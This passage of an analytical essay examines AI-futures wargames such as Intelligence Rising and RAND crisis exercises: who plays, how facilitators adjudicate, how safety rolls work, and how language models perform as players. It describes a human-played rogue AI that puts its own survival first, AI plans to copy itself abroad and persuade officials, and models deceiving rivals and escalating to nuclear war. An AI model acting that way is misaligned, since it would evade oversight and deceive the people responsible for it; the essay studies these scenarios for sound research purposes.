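In some government exercises, officials play offices they have held, and some researchers have tried using language models as players. But most AI games still have to use people who have never held the power they have in the game.

Green's results are somewhat reassuring, because most of his role-players were students who did not resemble the people they played. In one session on British Steel, he gave the chairman's role to "natural leaders" and the financial and planning roles to people who were good with numbers. Five of those eight groups reached the real decision, compared with five of the nine groups with randomly assigned roles. For the nurses' strike, he also recruited two groups with relevant experience, including union negotiators, managers and professional mediators. Neither reached an agreement in an hour and a half, but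 both named the real outcome as the one they would have reached. Of the 20 student groups, 16 were right. These samples are far too small to show that experience doesn't matter, but they show no sign that it gives a large advantage.

Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz (2006) found bigger differences when they gave students and military officers the same counter-terrorism problem. The two groups decided differently enough that the researchers warned against using students as substitutes. Joshua Kertzer, however, later reviewed experiments on both elites and the public and found that the two groups usually responded to experimental changes in similar ways. He also found that many gaps in their attitudes came from demographic differences such as age and education rather than from expertise.

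These findings are compatible if students are more willing than officials to order a cyberattack in general but react the same way to a particular event. In an invented example, students attack in 50% of games when a rival races ahead and 40% when it pauses, while officials attack in 20% and 10%. Games with students would greatly overestimate how likely officials are to attack, but they would correctly measure the effect of the pause, which lowers the chance of an attack by 10 percentage points in both groups. Since leverage is a difference between two probabilities, games with students may be better at measuring leverage than at predicting how a crisis ends.

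Students may choose violence more readily than real leaders would. Reid Pauly studied 26 political-military games that MIT ran between 1958 and 1972, with diplomats, military officers and nuclear strategists among the players. The players used nuclear weapons in only two of the games. Pauly also found that elite players were more reluctant to use them than non-elites were, mostly because of concerns about deterrence, practicality and reputation. If the same holds for AI games, those with young players will contain more attacks on data centres and more wars than real leaders would choose. Designers should therefore be wary of using student games to estimate how often an AI race leads to war.

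### Who played Intelligence Rising

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give the most detailed account of an AI game's players. In their 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the players tended to be younger, better educated and more affluent people from Europe and North America. The facilitators found groups by word of mouth. Twenty-one of the games took place in Britain, seven in the United States, one in Singapore and none in China, and eight were entirely online. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk or work on it.

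The players knew a lot about AI. In 25 of the 43 games, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. That should make their research strategies more realistic, but it doesn't teach them how a Chinese president deals with the Politburo. It also means many players shared the same worries. In almost every game at least one team championed AI safety, which the researchers concede may reflect the players' own views or a cynical attempt to gain soft power. To some extent, players' choices also followed their professional backgrounds. Those with technical backgrounds often concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to regulation and markets.

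Many players were more comfortable playing Western actors than Chinese ones. In the online game where the American team let Alphabet break the agreement, the player acting for China spent the early rounds building a good international reputation while secretly gaining cyber power. When Alphabet openly started work on AGI, he attacked its headquarters in California. He thought afterwards that he had been too calculating about China's influence abroad, because real Chinese politicians probably care more about keeping their positions at home.

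This weakness affects one of Gruetzemacher and colleagues' more surprising conclusions. Players usually portrayed China as at least as careful about AI safety as the United States, and over the years the facilitators grew more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. The facilitators may be right, but the games are weak evidence for their view because the play mostly reflects what educated Westerners think a sensible Chinese government would do.

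Playing American presidents raised a different difficulty. The game holds a US election every two turns, so the same players may have to play a Democrat and, an hour later, a Republican. Even US citizens struggled to switch quickly. New Republican presidents varied a great deal from game to game, and their arrival often damaged trust and existing agreements. The researchers take this variation as a sign of how uncertain real American politics is, but it could equally come from players improvising because they had little idea how to play a Republican. Organisers could test this by giving the role to several people who have worked for Republican presidents and seeing whether their play varies as much.

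The people who run AI companies were even harder to portray. Avin and colleagues found that many players had at least some idea of what a US president wants and can do, but not of what technology chief executives or heads of AI labs do. The information sheets help, and a good facilitator can too, but players who learn the job from the facilitator will tend to do it as the facilitator imagines it. As the number of possible research projects grew, some players chose at random or settled quickly for something good enough. Avin and colleagues suspect that real labs may face the same problem, although a chief executive has staff to compare the options and more time to choose than the few minutes a player gets.

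Only four of the 43 games were for groups from AI companies, so people from outside those companies played most of the chief executives. This matters a lot because two of the game's four teams are companies. If players don't know that a chief executive needs the board's approval for a merger, or how quickly researchers would leave over a broken promise, they will give that executive too much freedom.

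Over the four years, players arrived knowing more about AI risk and portrayed their roles with more confidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues were not sure that this confidence meant the portrayals were accurate. They relied on facilitators' recollections and notes, and did not put the same decisions to Chinese officials or company chiefs for comparison. A facilitator can see when a player is unsure what Xi Jinping would do, but has no similar sign that a confident player is wrong.

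## How rules turn a choice into a consequence

An order from a player cast as president achieves only what the rules and the facilitator allow, however well the player imitates a president. Two groups could make the same decisions and reach different endings because one facilitator required a dice roll and the other approved the action without one. Intelligence Rising is a useful example because its designers have described much of how it works.

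### One turn of Intelligence Rising

A game has four to six turns, each of which takes about half an hour and represents two years. The player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, gives each team ten minutes at the start to get into character, go to its "headquarters" and devise a strategy.

The teams negotiate before they act, and the wording of a deal can matter a lot. In the online game where China attacked Alphabet, the United States and China drafted a treaty in a hurry. One draft required China to sign a no-hacking agreement and give up a point of cyber power. The Chinese player left that line out of the next draft, the American player signed without noticing, and China kept building up the cyber power it later used in the attack.

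Each team then chooses two policy actions, at least one of which must be public. A team can propose anything from a new tax to a military strike. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say the limit creates an "attention economy", in which doing one thing means giving up another. One of the American players realised that Alphabet was about to go for AGI when the team had already used both its actions, and spent the remaining two minutes in a panic. The player only later thought of shouting out an order to invade Alphabet and letting the facilitator decide whether that was legal.

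Every team has the same limit on how many actions it can take in a two-year turn, whereas a real president has no such quota. The US government can attempt no more in a turn than Tencent can, although it may have more power behind each attempt. This probably makes the companies seem more equal to the states than they are.

Each team also assigns its researchers to projects on the technology tree, a chart showing which advances must come before others. In the early version that Avin and colleagues describe, teams could do this work publicly or secretly, and they rolled one die for each unit of research talent on a project. In the player briefing, a 5 or 6 on a six-sided die is a success.

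If one success is enough to finish a project, one unit of talent has a 33% chance of finishing it, two units have 56%, four have 80% and six have 91%. A team with four units averages 0.8 technologies a turn if it puts them all on one project, and 1.1 if it splits them evenly between two. Teams therefore do better to spread their researchers out until a single technology could decide the game, and to concentrate them after that.

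Teams commit to all of this without knowing what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves everything at once. This is fair, because nobody gains by waiting, but it delays reactions. If a company openly starts building AGI, its rivals normally can't respond until the next turn, two years later in the story, whereas a real government could send inspectors the same week. Whoever moves first may therefore have more leverage in the game than in reality.

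Teams can use their powers to support a policy action. China's attack on Alphabet used three points of hard power for a military strike and seven of cyber power to damage Alphabet's servers and block an American response. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of talent to roll for AGI, which gave it a one-in-three chance under the briefing's rule, and the roll failed. If Alphabet had kept six units (an invented number), its chance would have been 91%, so the attack would have cut the probability by 58 percentage points.

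After the dice are rolled, the facilitator updates each team's soft power, hard power, cyber power and budget, along with global stability, which all the teams share. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe global stability falling from 7 to 2 or 3. If it reaches zero, everyone loses, so an attack that lowers stability by one point carries little risk at the start but is very dangerous near the end. The facilitator then narrates the new state of the world, and the teams start negotiating again.

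### The safety roll

A game can end when a team deploys a transformative technology, which the briefing defines as either AGI or comprehensive AI services (CAIS), a large collection of specialised systems that together do what an AGI would do. Each team that deploys makes its own safety roll, and safety work earlier in the game improves its odds. If any deployed system is unsafe, the game ends badly for every team. In the online game, China chose CAIS and spent years checking its safety before deployment. The facilitator rolled a ten-sided die, and the system was safe.

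The consequences of this rule are easy to calculate. As an illustration with invented odds, suppose that three teams deploy and their systems are safe with probabilities $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$. The rolls are independent, so the chance of a good ending is:

$$P(\text{good ending})=s_1\,s_2\,s_3$$

If each of three teams has a 0.8 chance of being safe, the chance that all three are safe is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512. If one team does enough extra safety work to raise its own chance to 0.95, the joint chance becomes 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.608, a gain of 0.096. The same work would have gained 0.15 if that team had been the only one to deploy. The gain is smaller with three teams because one team's extra work only helps when the other two teams' systems are also safe.

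If all three teams raise their chances to 0.95, the joint chance rises by 0.345 to 0.857, a gain about 3.6 times what one team achieves alone. With more teams, a single team's caution raises the joint chance by less. If six teams deploy at 0.8 each, the joint chance is only 0.262, and one team's improvement to 0.95 adds 0.049.

This calculation involves no player decisions. Cooperation is decisive, and one company's caution has little effect, because the rule multiplies the teams' chances together. So when facilitators report that games went well only if the teams cooperated, they are partly describing an effect of that rule. Play can still provide evidence about whether players manage to cooperate.

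A team that stays out altogether raises the joint chance from 0.512 to 0.64, a bigger gain than it gets by deploying carefully. The joint chance is highest, at 0.95, when two teams stay out and the third deploys carefully. Under this rule, an agreement to let one careful team win is therefore safer than an agreement that everybody will be careful. This may partly explain why the facilitators grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory under a suitable treaty.

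Other rules would be just as easy to defend. One could be that the first transformative system gives its owner so much power that later ones hardly matter. Another could be that a safe system can protect the world from unsafe ones. The table shows the chance of a good ending under each rule, using the same invented odds.

| Rule | All three teams at 0.8 | One team at 0.95 | All three teams at 0.95 |
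|---|---|---|---|
| Any unsafe system ruins the ending | 0.512 | 0.608 | 0.857 |
| The first system deployed decides the ending | 0.8 | 0.95 if that team is first, otherwise 0.8 | 0.95 |
| One safe system protects against unsafe ones | 0.992 | 0.998 | 0.9999 |

If the first system decides everything, a careful company has a leverage of 0.15 when it is ahead and none when it is behind, so caution that loses it the lead is useless. If one safe system is enough, extra caution hardly matters to anyone. Researchers still disagree on the technical question of whether a well-behaved AI could contain a badly behaved one, and the answer determines which rule is closest to the truth. The designers of Intelligence Rising had to pick an answer, and their choice largely determines how much any one team can do about safety.

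Separate rolls also make the teams' failures independent, but AI companies often use similar methods. Suppose all three systems depend on the same safety technique, which works with probability 0.8. The systems then succeed or fail together, so the chance that all three succeed is 0.8 instead of 0.512. If one team improves its own version, the outcome doesn't improve, because the other two still fail in the same cases as before.

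But shared methods can also make one company very influential. If a company discovers how to raise a system's safety from 0.8 to 0.95 and gives the method to both its rivals, the joint chance rises from 0.512 to 0.857 (with separate rolls). Under the standard rule, the company's leverage is then 0.345, compared with only 0.096 if it keeps the method to itself. Players in the online game recognized this early, and their first agreement put all safety results in the public domain.

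### What the facilitator decides

Avin and colleagues acknowledge that results in their early, unstructured games depended heavily on the facilitator's "world model". They tried to keep that model sound by following research on AI and AI strategy. According to CSER, the later written rules cover random events, but somebody must still judge whether an open-ended policy action is possible and how likely it is to work.

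Suppose the American team wants to nationalise Alphabet. The facilitator could let the president do it by decree, or could require a dice roll to decide whether Congress agrees. If the roll succeeds one time in three, the president has a third as much influence over who owns the company as under the decree. Congress can constrain real presidents, so requiring a roll is sensible, but the one-in-three odds are still a guess.

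Elections raise a similar problem. The facilitator rolls dice to see who wins the US presidency, and somebody has to decide whether events in the game should change the odds. If the odds are fixed, a president can ruin the economy without hurting the party's chances, and domestic politics puts no pressure on the American team. Changing them requires the facilitator to judge how much a treaty or a scandal affects voters. In the online game, a populist Republican won largely because of the scandal over Alphabet. The American team then offered to submit to Chinese rule to prevent a catastrophe. The facilitator gave this a very low chance of success under such a president, and the roll failed.

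Earlier rulings had helped cause that crisis. The teams believed their treaty had frozen AI development until the facilitator explained that companies nobody was playing, such as Sony and OpenAI, would continue their work. Alphabet's player began to worry that one of them would reach transformative AI first, which gave him a reason to break the treaty. He wanted to do the research in secret but did not understand how secret actions worked, so he assigned his researchers openly and could not hide them afterwards. The facilitator later wrote that Alphabet could plausibly have kept the project hidden from the US government, and that dice should have decided whether it did.

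The Chinese player had considered only anonymous cyberattacks. The facilitator mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. With different answers on these points, the same players might not have gone to war.

This doesn't mean the facilitator ran the game badly. He had minutes to answer questions nobody had prepared for, and he was open about what he would change. But a facilitator who answers such questions has at least as much influence over the ending as most players do. Downes-Martin (2013) makes this argument about military games in *Adjudication*. He thinks organisers wrongly treat adjudicators as impartial controllers when they are really "dominant players". He says the usual methods break down on novel problems with little experience or data behind them, such as a regional nuclear war. An AI transition is surely another such problem.

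More detailed rules would help only so much. In slides on adjudication, Mouat (2025) classes politics, influence and cyber operations as "unmeasurable" contests, where human nature or a lack of data matters more than anything a designer could put in a table. Two of Intelligence Rising's three powers, soft power and cyber power, belong to that class. A cyber power score of seven makes an attack easier to adjudicate, but the score is still based on somebody's judgement.

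The people making these judgements also drew the conclusions. Gruetzemacher, Avin and Fox developed the game, served as its senior facilitators and co-wrote the study of its 43 runs. An elicitation expert used structured questions to draw out their recollections. Asking them makes sense because designers know their game best. But if they believed from the start that AI races end badly without cooperation, that belief could have influenced the safety rule, hundreds of rulings, and then which games they remembered best. Structured questions can't separate these effects, because the same few people were responsible for all three.

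### When the next turn is already written

A scripted exercise avoids most of these rulings because no one has to determine the effects of the players' decisions. If $O$ is the spread of the AI agents in RAND's Los Angeles exercise, then $P(O\mid a)=P(O\mid b)=1$ for any two recommendations $a$ and $b$, so every player's leverage over it is zero. This result comes from the script, so it doesn't mean real advisers would be helpless.

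Scripting makes it easier for researchers to study the deliberation. Each group receives nearly the same news at the same moment, so if one group wants to retaliate against China and another wants to cooperate with it, the difference comes from the people and their discussion. In an adjudicated game, the groups face different situations after a turn or two, so it's hard to tell whether they disagree or are responding to different events. Even the RAND runs weren't identical, though, because Smith and colleagues slightly changed the scenario and the options between sessions to sharpen the discussion.

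At the end of the second turn, the facilitator asks the players to reassess their original advice. Some versions of the exercise also ask what could have prevented the crisis. The answers can help with planning, but they are poor evidence of what the players could have known earlier, because by then the players have learned who was behind the attack.

Players in a scripted exercise can still have leverage over each other. An organiser could run the same scenario with and without a Treasury secretary and compare how often the group recommends shutting down computer networks. That would measure the secretary's leverage over the recommendation, but not over whether the shutdown works.

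Designers can also write several possible second turns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues compare games with predetermined outcomes to a Choose Your Own Adventure story, in which the reader picks a path through pages the author has already written. Suppose RAND wrote one second turn in which an early shutdown had contained the agents, and another in which nobody had tried a shutdown and the agents had spread. The advisers' choice would then fully determine whether the agents spread, because the writer had decided that shutdowns work.

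### Making rulings easier to check

One remedy is to leave adjudication to a white cell, a group that neither designed the game nor runs it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that white cells help when a game needs objectivity or when players might distrust the facilitator. They also note that full-scale wargames, which often need many such people, take months or more than a year to plan. That much staffing and planning would be hard to justify for a four-hour workshop.

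Separate adjudicators are also not automatically independent. Downes-Martin (2014), in *Your Boss, Players, and Sponsor*, warns that the game director's superiors, senior players and sponsors frequently try to influence a wargame's design, even during play. Outsiders also have opinions about AI. It might be better to have two outsiders estimate the odds of the same action without consulting each other, which takes fairly little effort. If one says 20% and the other says 70%, any conclusion that depends on that action is weak.

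Players can also contest a ruling before the referee rolls the dice. In a matrix game, a format invented by Chris Engle, players argue for why their action should succeed, their opponents argue against it, and the referee then sets the odds. This brings out knowledge that the referee lacks, such as how a company's board would react to a takeover. But it also means that free adjudication takes up all the participants' time as well as the referees', according to CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*. If four teams each take two policy actions a turn and each action is argued for three minutes, the arguments use up 24 minutes of a half-hour turn, leaving six minutes for everything else, including negotiation.

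Published rules would let outsiders do calculations like the one about the safety roll without attending a game. When a reader asked for the rules of Intelligence Rising, the developers shared their introductory slides but said that many rules were still in development and known only to them. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, by contrast, publishes the briefings, players' handbooks and facilitator's guide for one of its crisis wargames. Facilitators run most of that game from a script so that different groups have a similar experience.

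Players who know every rule may start to exploit them. Turn Zero's *The jobs AI can't do in a wargame* (2026), an article by the Australian wargamer James Moorhouse, mentions teams that play "the rules instead of the problem". A team that knows exactly how much safety work it needs for a good roll may do that much and stop, which no real company could do. Organisers could avoid this by publishing the full rules only after the last game in a series.

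Rerunning a game from a saved state would come closest to measuring leverage directly. For example, the organisers could record everything at the start of the fourth turn, then have some groups continue with a company launching its system and others with the company delaying. To find out only how much luck mattered within a turn, they can keep the players' decisions and roll the dice again, which takes almost no effort. Finding out how people would respond requires new players, since the original ones already know what happened.

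Human reruns also require many games. In the earlier example, one team's caution raised the chance of a good ending from 0.512 to 0.608. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, researchers would need about 415 games with the cautious choice and another 415 without it. The 43 games of Intelligence Rising took almost 200 hours. At that rate, 830 games would take nearly 4,000 hours, so human reruns are realistic only for choices with very large effects.

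Language models could make wargames much easier to rerun. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in the CIA's journal, describes a platform whose models can play open-ended wargames, invent new events in response to players' decisions and evaluate the outcomes. But if the same model adjudicated a thousand reruns, they would all rest on the same assumptions. In a game from Contrary Research, a language model already resolves all five teams' actions at once, and the organisers advertise that there are "no dice" and "no luck". The outcomes still depend on judgement, but the odds are hidden. With dice, a player who loses a roll at 20% can at least argue that the chance should have been 50%.

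The debrief is the safeguard that takes the least effort, and small changes would make it more useful. Facilitators could write down the odds of each important action, with a sentence of reasoning, before they roll. Players would then be disputing a recorded number instead of everyone's memory. Moorhouse adds that when a senior player publicly objects to a ruling, somebody with enough standing has to make and defend the decision, and that a written rubric helps. If the objection turns out to be valid, the organisers can work out which later events depended on the ruling. In the online game, that would have meant asking whether China would still have attacked if Alphabet had kept its project secret.

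## How the AI itself is cast

Nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising. Until a team deploys it, the AI does what its owners want, apart from accidents the facilitator introduces. Other games present the AI as an event that has already happened, or have a person or a language model play it. This choice affects how much the human players can do. Suppose the US president orders a company to switch off its newest AI. Only people can defy the order if the AI is just a technology, but an AI with its own player may have copied itself to a data centre abroad in the previous turn.

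### A technology that teams own

In Intelligence Rising, a team can build, hide, share or lose an AI, much as it could a new type of aircraft. Theft of algorithmic secrets or of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) was among the most common events Gruetzemacher and colleagues saw in their games, and a stolen AI works as well for the thief as for its first owner.

People therefore control the AI completely until the final dice roll, and not at all afterwards. A team can't deploy an unsafe AGI, notice that something is wrong and switch it off, because a failed safety roll ends the game. The game understates people's ability to learn from warnings if real systems misbehave in smaller ways first. It also overstates what testing achieves if a real system could behave well through years of it and change once deployed.

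Leaving out an AI player does little harm when the question is whether governments keep treaties or steal from each other. But a game without an AI player can't show an AI turning two governments against each other, even if that is one of the more likely ways for people to lose control.

### An event that officials react to

In RAND's Los Angeles exercise, the AI agents are already spreading when the president's advisers find out about them. Participants in the Institute for Security and Technology's 2025 exercise also had to respond to a crisis caused by AI. The AI in these exercises plays the role that "nature" played in RAND's political games of the 1950s.

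An AI cast as a hazard, like a storm, doesn't respond to what the players do. If officials discuss shutting down the data centres where it is running, it can't move to others, offer the officials a deal or feed them false reports. A plan may therefore look good in the discussion only because nobody opposed it.

Casting the AI as a disaster rather than an opponent suits a two-hour session with busy officials. They don't have to accept any theory about what an AI would want, and they can concentrate on practical questions such as who may order a shutdown. But they don't practise the skills they would need if the AI were watching what they did.

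### A person in the AI's seat

In June 2025 Steven Adler described in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, how he had spent an afternoon as "a rogue artificial intelligence". Adler, who had previously worked on safety at OpenAI, was one of the dozen players in the AI Futures Project's exercise. Each player pursued a character's goals, drawing on experience in fields such as AI and national security.

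The AI that Adler played grew more capable with each half-hour round, at the pace forecast in AI 2027, and could train even more powerful AI systems. It was therefore becoming one of the actors who decide what gets built next, whereas in Intelligence Rising only people make that decision.

Adler's opening dice roll, which set the AI's values, went badly for humanity. His character wasn't evil, but if forced to choose, it would preserve itself rather than do what was right for humanity.

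The dice reflect Adler's belief, shared by the AI Futures Project, that nobody yet knows how to make AI systems behave as intended, so good values would be a matter of luck. The game starts after a company has built the AI, and this roll came before the players had made any decisions, so they could not influence the AI's initial values. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, earlier safety work improves the odds of the final roll. Someone who thinks that current training methods mostly work would find Adler's dice too pessimistic and would want the company's past decisions to affect the result.

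The values he rolled still left the other players some influence. An AI that puts its own survival first has no reason to fight people who don't threaten it, so the president could avoid a conflict by not trying to delete it. With a more hostile roll, the same restraint would only have given the AI time to prepare. A player's influence can therefore depend on someone else's dice roll.

Adler acknowledged the main weakness of this casting: "I'm not actually a superintelligence." He thought his plans were probably all worse than a real one's would be. He was also one person with half an hour per round, whereas an advanced AI might run as thousands of copies throughout the months the round represented.

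### What an AI player's success or failure tells us

A more capable system could find any plan that Adler could find, so if a person playing the AI takes control in a fairly adjudicated game, we have a reason to look for the same weakness in the real world. A failed attempt doesn't rule out a weakness, because a cleverer player might have succeeded.

How much we learn from a success depends on how often the facilitator accepts plans that wouldn't work. As an invented example, suppose we start by thinking there is a 50% chance that a workable plan exists, of a kind this player would find in 30% of games. The facilitator always accepts a workable plan, and accepts an unworkable one with probability $f$. If $q$ is the player's chance of finding the plan when there is one, a success multiplies the odds that it exists by:

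$$\frac{q+(1-q)f}{f}$$

A failure multiplies the odds that a workable plan exists by $1-q$, which is 0.7 here, however strict the facilitator is. The table shows the resulting probabilities.

| Chance that the facilitator accepts an unworkable plan | After the AI player succeeds | After the AI player fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 41% |
| 5% | 87% | 41% |
| 30% | 63% | 41% |

With a strict facilitator, one success is nearly conclusive and one failure changes little. With a lax one, a success raises the probability by 13 percentage points and a failure lowers it by 9.

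If ten such players all failed independently, the probability would fall to about 3%. But players who have read the same scenarios tend to miss the same plans, so their failures are not independent. And however many people fail, we learn almost nothing about plans that no human would think of.

The AI's opponents also affect the result. A dozen people around a table are much easier to outwit than a government with thousands of security staff, so the AI's success may only show that the players were an easy target. But the players know they are in a game about dangerous AI and are likely to be suspicious from the start, whereas a real president might have relied on the system for a year and come to trust it. It would help if organisers asked the human players in the debrief what had made them suspicious, and whether they would have noticed it in an ordinary week at work.

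Even a completely fair success by the AI player shows only what an AI with that character's values could do. Adler's character got its interest in self-preservation from a dice roll, so his game isn't evidence of how likely real systems are to have that interest.

### When the facilitator makes the AI too powerful

Facilitators may also give the AI abilities that real systems lack. Persuasion is probably the easiest to exaggerate. An AI needs a security flaw to seize a data centre and factories to build robots, and a facilitator can ask whether these exist. Persuasion requires only words, and nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be. A facilitator who thinks it could talk anyone into anything may simply rule that a general has handed over control of his troops.

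One generous ruling can make a whole plan look realistic. Suppose an AI has to copy itself out of the company, hide the copy and persuade a general, and the facilitator gives each step a 70% chance. The plan then works 34% of the time. If the real chance of persuading the general is 10%, the plan works only 5% of the time.

When someone at the table plays the person the AI is trying to persuade, a simple partial remedy is to make the AI player persuade them by talking. The president's player, for example, then hears a real argument and can refuse. The remedy is only partial because players may give in too easily, since they risk losing only a game, while a real president could lose office or go to prison.

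If nobody is playing the person the AI is trying to persuade, the facilitator has to estimate the AI's chance of success. Ruling out unusually strong persuasion would bias the game against the AI, because future systems may be very good at it. It seems better to check afterwards whether the plan would have worked if the AI had been no more persuasive than a talented human. If so, the success is still informative, but otherwise it mainly reflects the facilitator's beliefs about persuasion.

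### Language models in human seats

A language model can play the AI or stand in for an absent president or company chief, and most of the evidence concerns models in human roles. According to Turn Zero's *Adapt the Doctrine, Not Just the Kit* (2026), it is now fairly normal for models to "play a decent (not perfect) Red cell", meaning the opposing side. Organisers can run a scenario with models thousands of times before any people play it, which is very useful if the models choose roughly as people would, but misleading otherwise.

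Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, tested this with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president during a crisis with China near Taiwan, choosing among 21 actions over two moves. By the second move, a new AI weapon had misfired and caused casualties among Chinese maritime militia, whatever the team had recommended in the first. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now long out of date, simulate teams in the same game.

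GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the experts did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. So a more capable model was not a better stand-in for a person. The models came closer to the experts in how they reacted to changes in the scenario. China's attitude affected both groups' choices, but the accuracy of the AI weapon did not. Only GPT-3.5 reacted to the crew's training. As with students playing officials, this gives some hope that models could be better for measuring the effect of a choice than for predicting the outcome. But with only 48 human teams, the researchers could easily have missed small effects.

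The models were much worse at imitating a group. One model wrote the whole discussion among six team members, and the researchers describe the result as "farcical harmony". Telling the model that the players were pacifists, or aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to what they chose. Such a model can't show what happens when a president replaces a cautious defence secretary with a reckless one. Current models may well do better, but anyone who wants to use them in place of human players should repeat this test first.

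In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University ran a wargame in which ChatGPT 4.0, by then an old model, played Russia. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes the exercise. In the scenario, 15 defence attachés and senior military representatives from 12 NATO countries faced a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The model's prompt listed Russia's priorities, gave a weight to each of several Russian institutions and included a penalty for risky escalation.

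When Norway tried to board the platform, the model playing Russia responded with armed coastguard ships, a protest at the UN, a ban on Arctic crude exports and staged footage that made the boarding look like aggression. The attachés split between those who wanted to keep up the pressure and those who feared losing the public argument. A good human opponent would also have given them a hard choice, but nobody ran the same crisis with people playing Russia, so it is unclear whether a human team would have done better.

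The model also made factual errors. It offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not sell to Poland, and it justified a "Scientific Safety Zone" by citing a maritime convention that does not provide for one. The Latvian attaché noticed the second error during play. A gamemaster had been checking the model's output, but only for obvious mistakes.

Experts on Russia who reviewed the moves found them too logical and measured. The model never threatened to use nuclear weapons and never had Putin contact another head of state directly. Its operations also ran without delays, corruption or muddled orders, which is an extreme form of Allison's problem of treating a government as a single mind. Wolfe attributes much of this to the prompt, which penalised escalation and gave Putin's regime the most weight but did not describe how Putin takes risks.

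### Why some models are calm and others start wars

Newer models have behaved very differently in other games. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for 21 games in all. Every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The models often used this difference to deceive each other. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and none ever chose accommodation or withdrawal.

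Deadlines had a large effect. Claude Sonnet 4 won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three that had a deadline. GPT-5.2 seemed passive when a game had no fixed end, but became willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant it was about to lose.

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in a larger experiment, in which four models played 320 games, 80 under each of four sets of rules. War broke out in 65% of the standard games, 81% of those with more players and 42.5% of those in which the players could communicate. When the models knew that the game would last exactly ten periods, every game ended in war. Some models went to war far more often than others, and GPT-5 did so in 96% of its games overall, but each change of rules shifted all four in the same direction.

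These results matter for AI games because most have a known final round. A model playing China in the last round of a three-round game may attack because no one can retaliate afterwards. Human players sometimes do the same, but a real Chinese president has no final round. Organisers can reduce the problem by not telling the models when the game will end.

The instructions given to AI players may matter even more than the deadline. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put two nuclear-armed states run by AI players into a crisis over a border dispute. The players set their own goals and avoided war. They avoided it again when the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the crisis escalated to nuclear strikes.

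League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. They also let the players describe their own moves instead of choosing from Payne's menu, so they can't tell which difference made their first two versions so much calmer than his games. Another explanation for the violence is that the models learned from texts with far more about coercion than about backing down, but the same training could hardly explain why League and Dawson's players changed so much between versions. Goals and rules clearly account for some of the violence, so whoever writes a model's brief may influence the ending more than any of the characters do.

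Models can also stop following the brief. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that models drifted significantly from their instructions within as few as eight rounds of conversation. Robinette and colleagues found in 2026 that several kinds of model still followed instructions less well as conversations grew longer. The first negotiation in an AI game might take more than eight exchanges. A model playing a hostile Chinese president could then become agreeable for reasons unrelated to the treaty on offer, and the treaty would seem more persuasive than it was.

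This is one form of "role collapse", one of five failures that *Position* (Matlin, 2026) identifies in open-ended wargames that use language models. The others are opaque adjudication, escalation through adjudication, failure of strategic imagination and "decision laundering". Adjudication particularly worries Matlin because a model's words can determine both what an actor attempts and what then happens in the simulated world. A few seminars at the US Army War College have already used language models to speed up adjudication, according to the college's online journal, War Room (2026).

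Matlin argues that nobody should base plans or policy on such a game without a safety case that others can audit, and that these games are currently best used to test AI systems that influence decisions. No one holds human facilitators to so strict a standard, though their reasoning can be just as hard to inspect. The standard is still reasonable when one model both plays and adjudicates, because there is no separate player to object when the model misjudges its own plan, as a human player could with a facilitator's ruling.

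Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that better models would solve the problem. People come to a game with grudges and favourites, forget things in ways nobody has mapped, and have a different idea of what winning means. She argues that a model draws on more information than the best-informed policy expert, which makes it a worse imitation of one.

Designers can build in some of this oddness. Payne made his models' memory of old moves fade but kept major betrayals vivid, which is roughly how a grudge works. The CIA's Snow Globe trial gave each AI agent a set temperament. But a designer who adds a grudge has to decide who holds it and how much it matters, while human players bring grudges the designer didn't know about. Cohen's objection is therefore strongest for exploratory games, which are run largely so that players can produce surprises. It matters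 less when organisers want to know whether a particular rule change makes war more likely.

### A language model as the AI

Her objection is much weaker when a model plays the AI itself, because an AI doesn't need to be odd in the way that people are. Cohen cites OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence that models do not behave like sensible wargame players, but that behaviour suits them to this role. A model may find technical plans that wouldn't occur to a person, and it can consider hundreds of them in the half-hour that Adler had for one round.

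A current model is still a stand-in for a more capable one, so we could learn little from its failures about what a superintelligence could do. We could learn from its successes only if the adjudicators were strict, and preferably human, since another copy of the model might accept the same bad plans. If the brief tells the model to value its own survival, the game can show how it would pursue that goal, but not whether future systems will have it. The model may also draw on the many stories about rogue AIs in its training data and play a villain from fiction.

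Organisers could compare people and models in the AI role fairly easily. They would save the position at the start of one round, give several people and several models the same brief and values, and collect a written plan from each. Security specialists who didn't know which plans came from models would then estimate each plan's chance of working. If the models' plans were rated more likely to work, a game with a person playing the AI would be underestimating the danger even from existing systems.

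## What repeated games found about who could change the outcome

A single game can end badly because of one careless treaty draft or one unlucky roll, so Gruetzemacher and colleagues looked for patterns across 43 games of Intelligence Rising that they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They describe their study as the first to report results from games about the future of AI.

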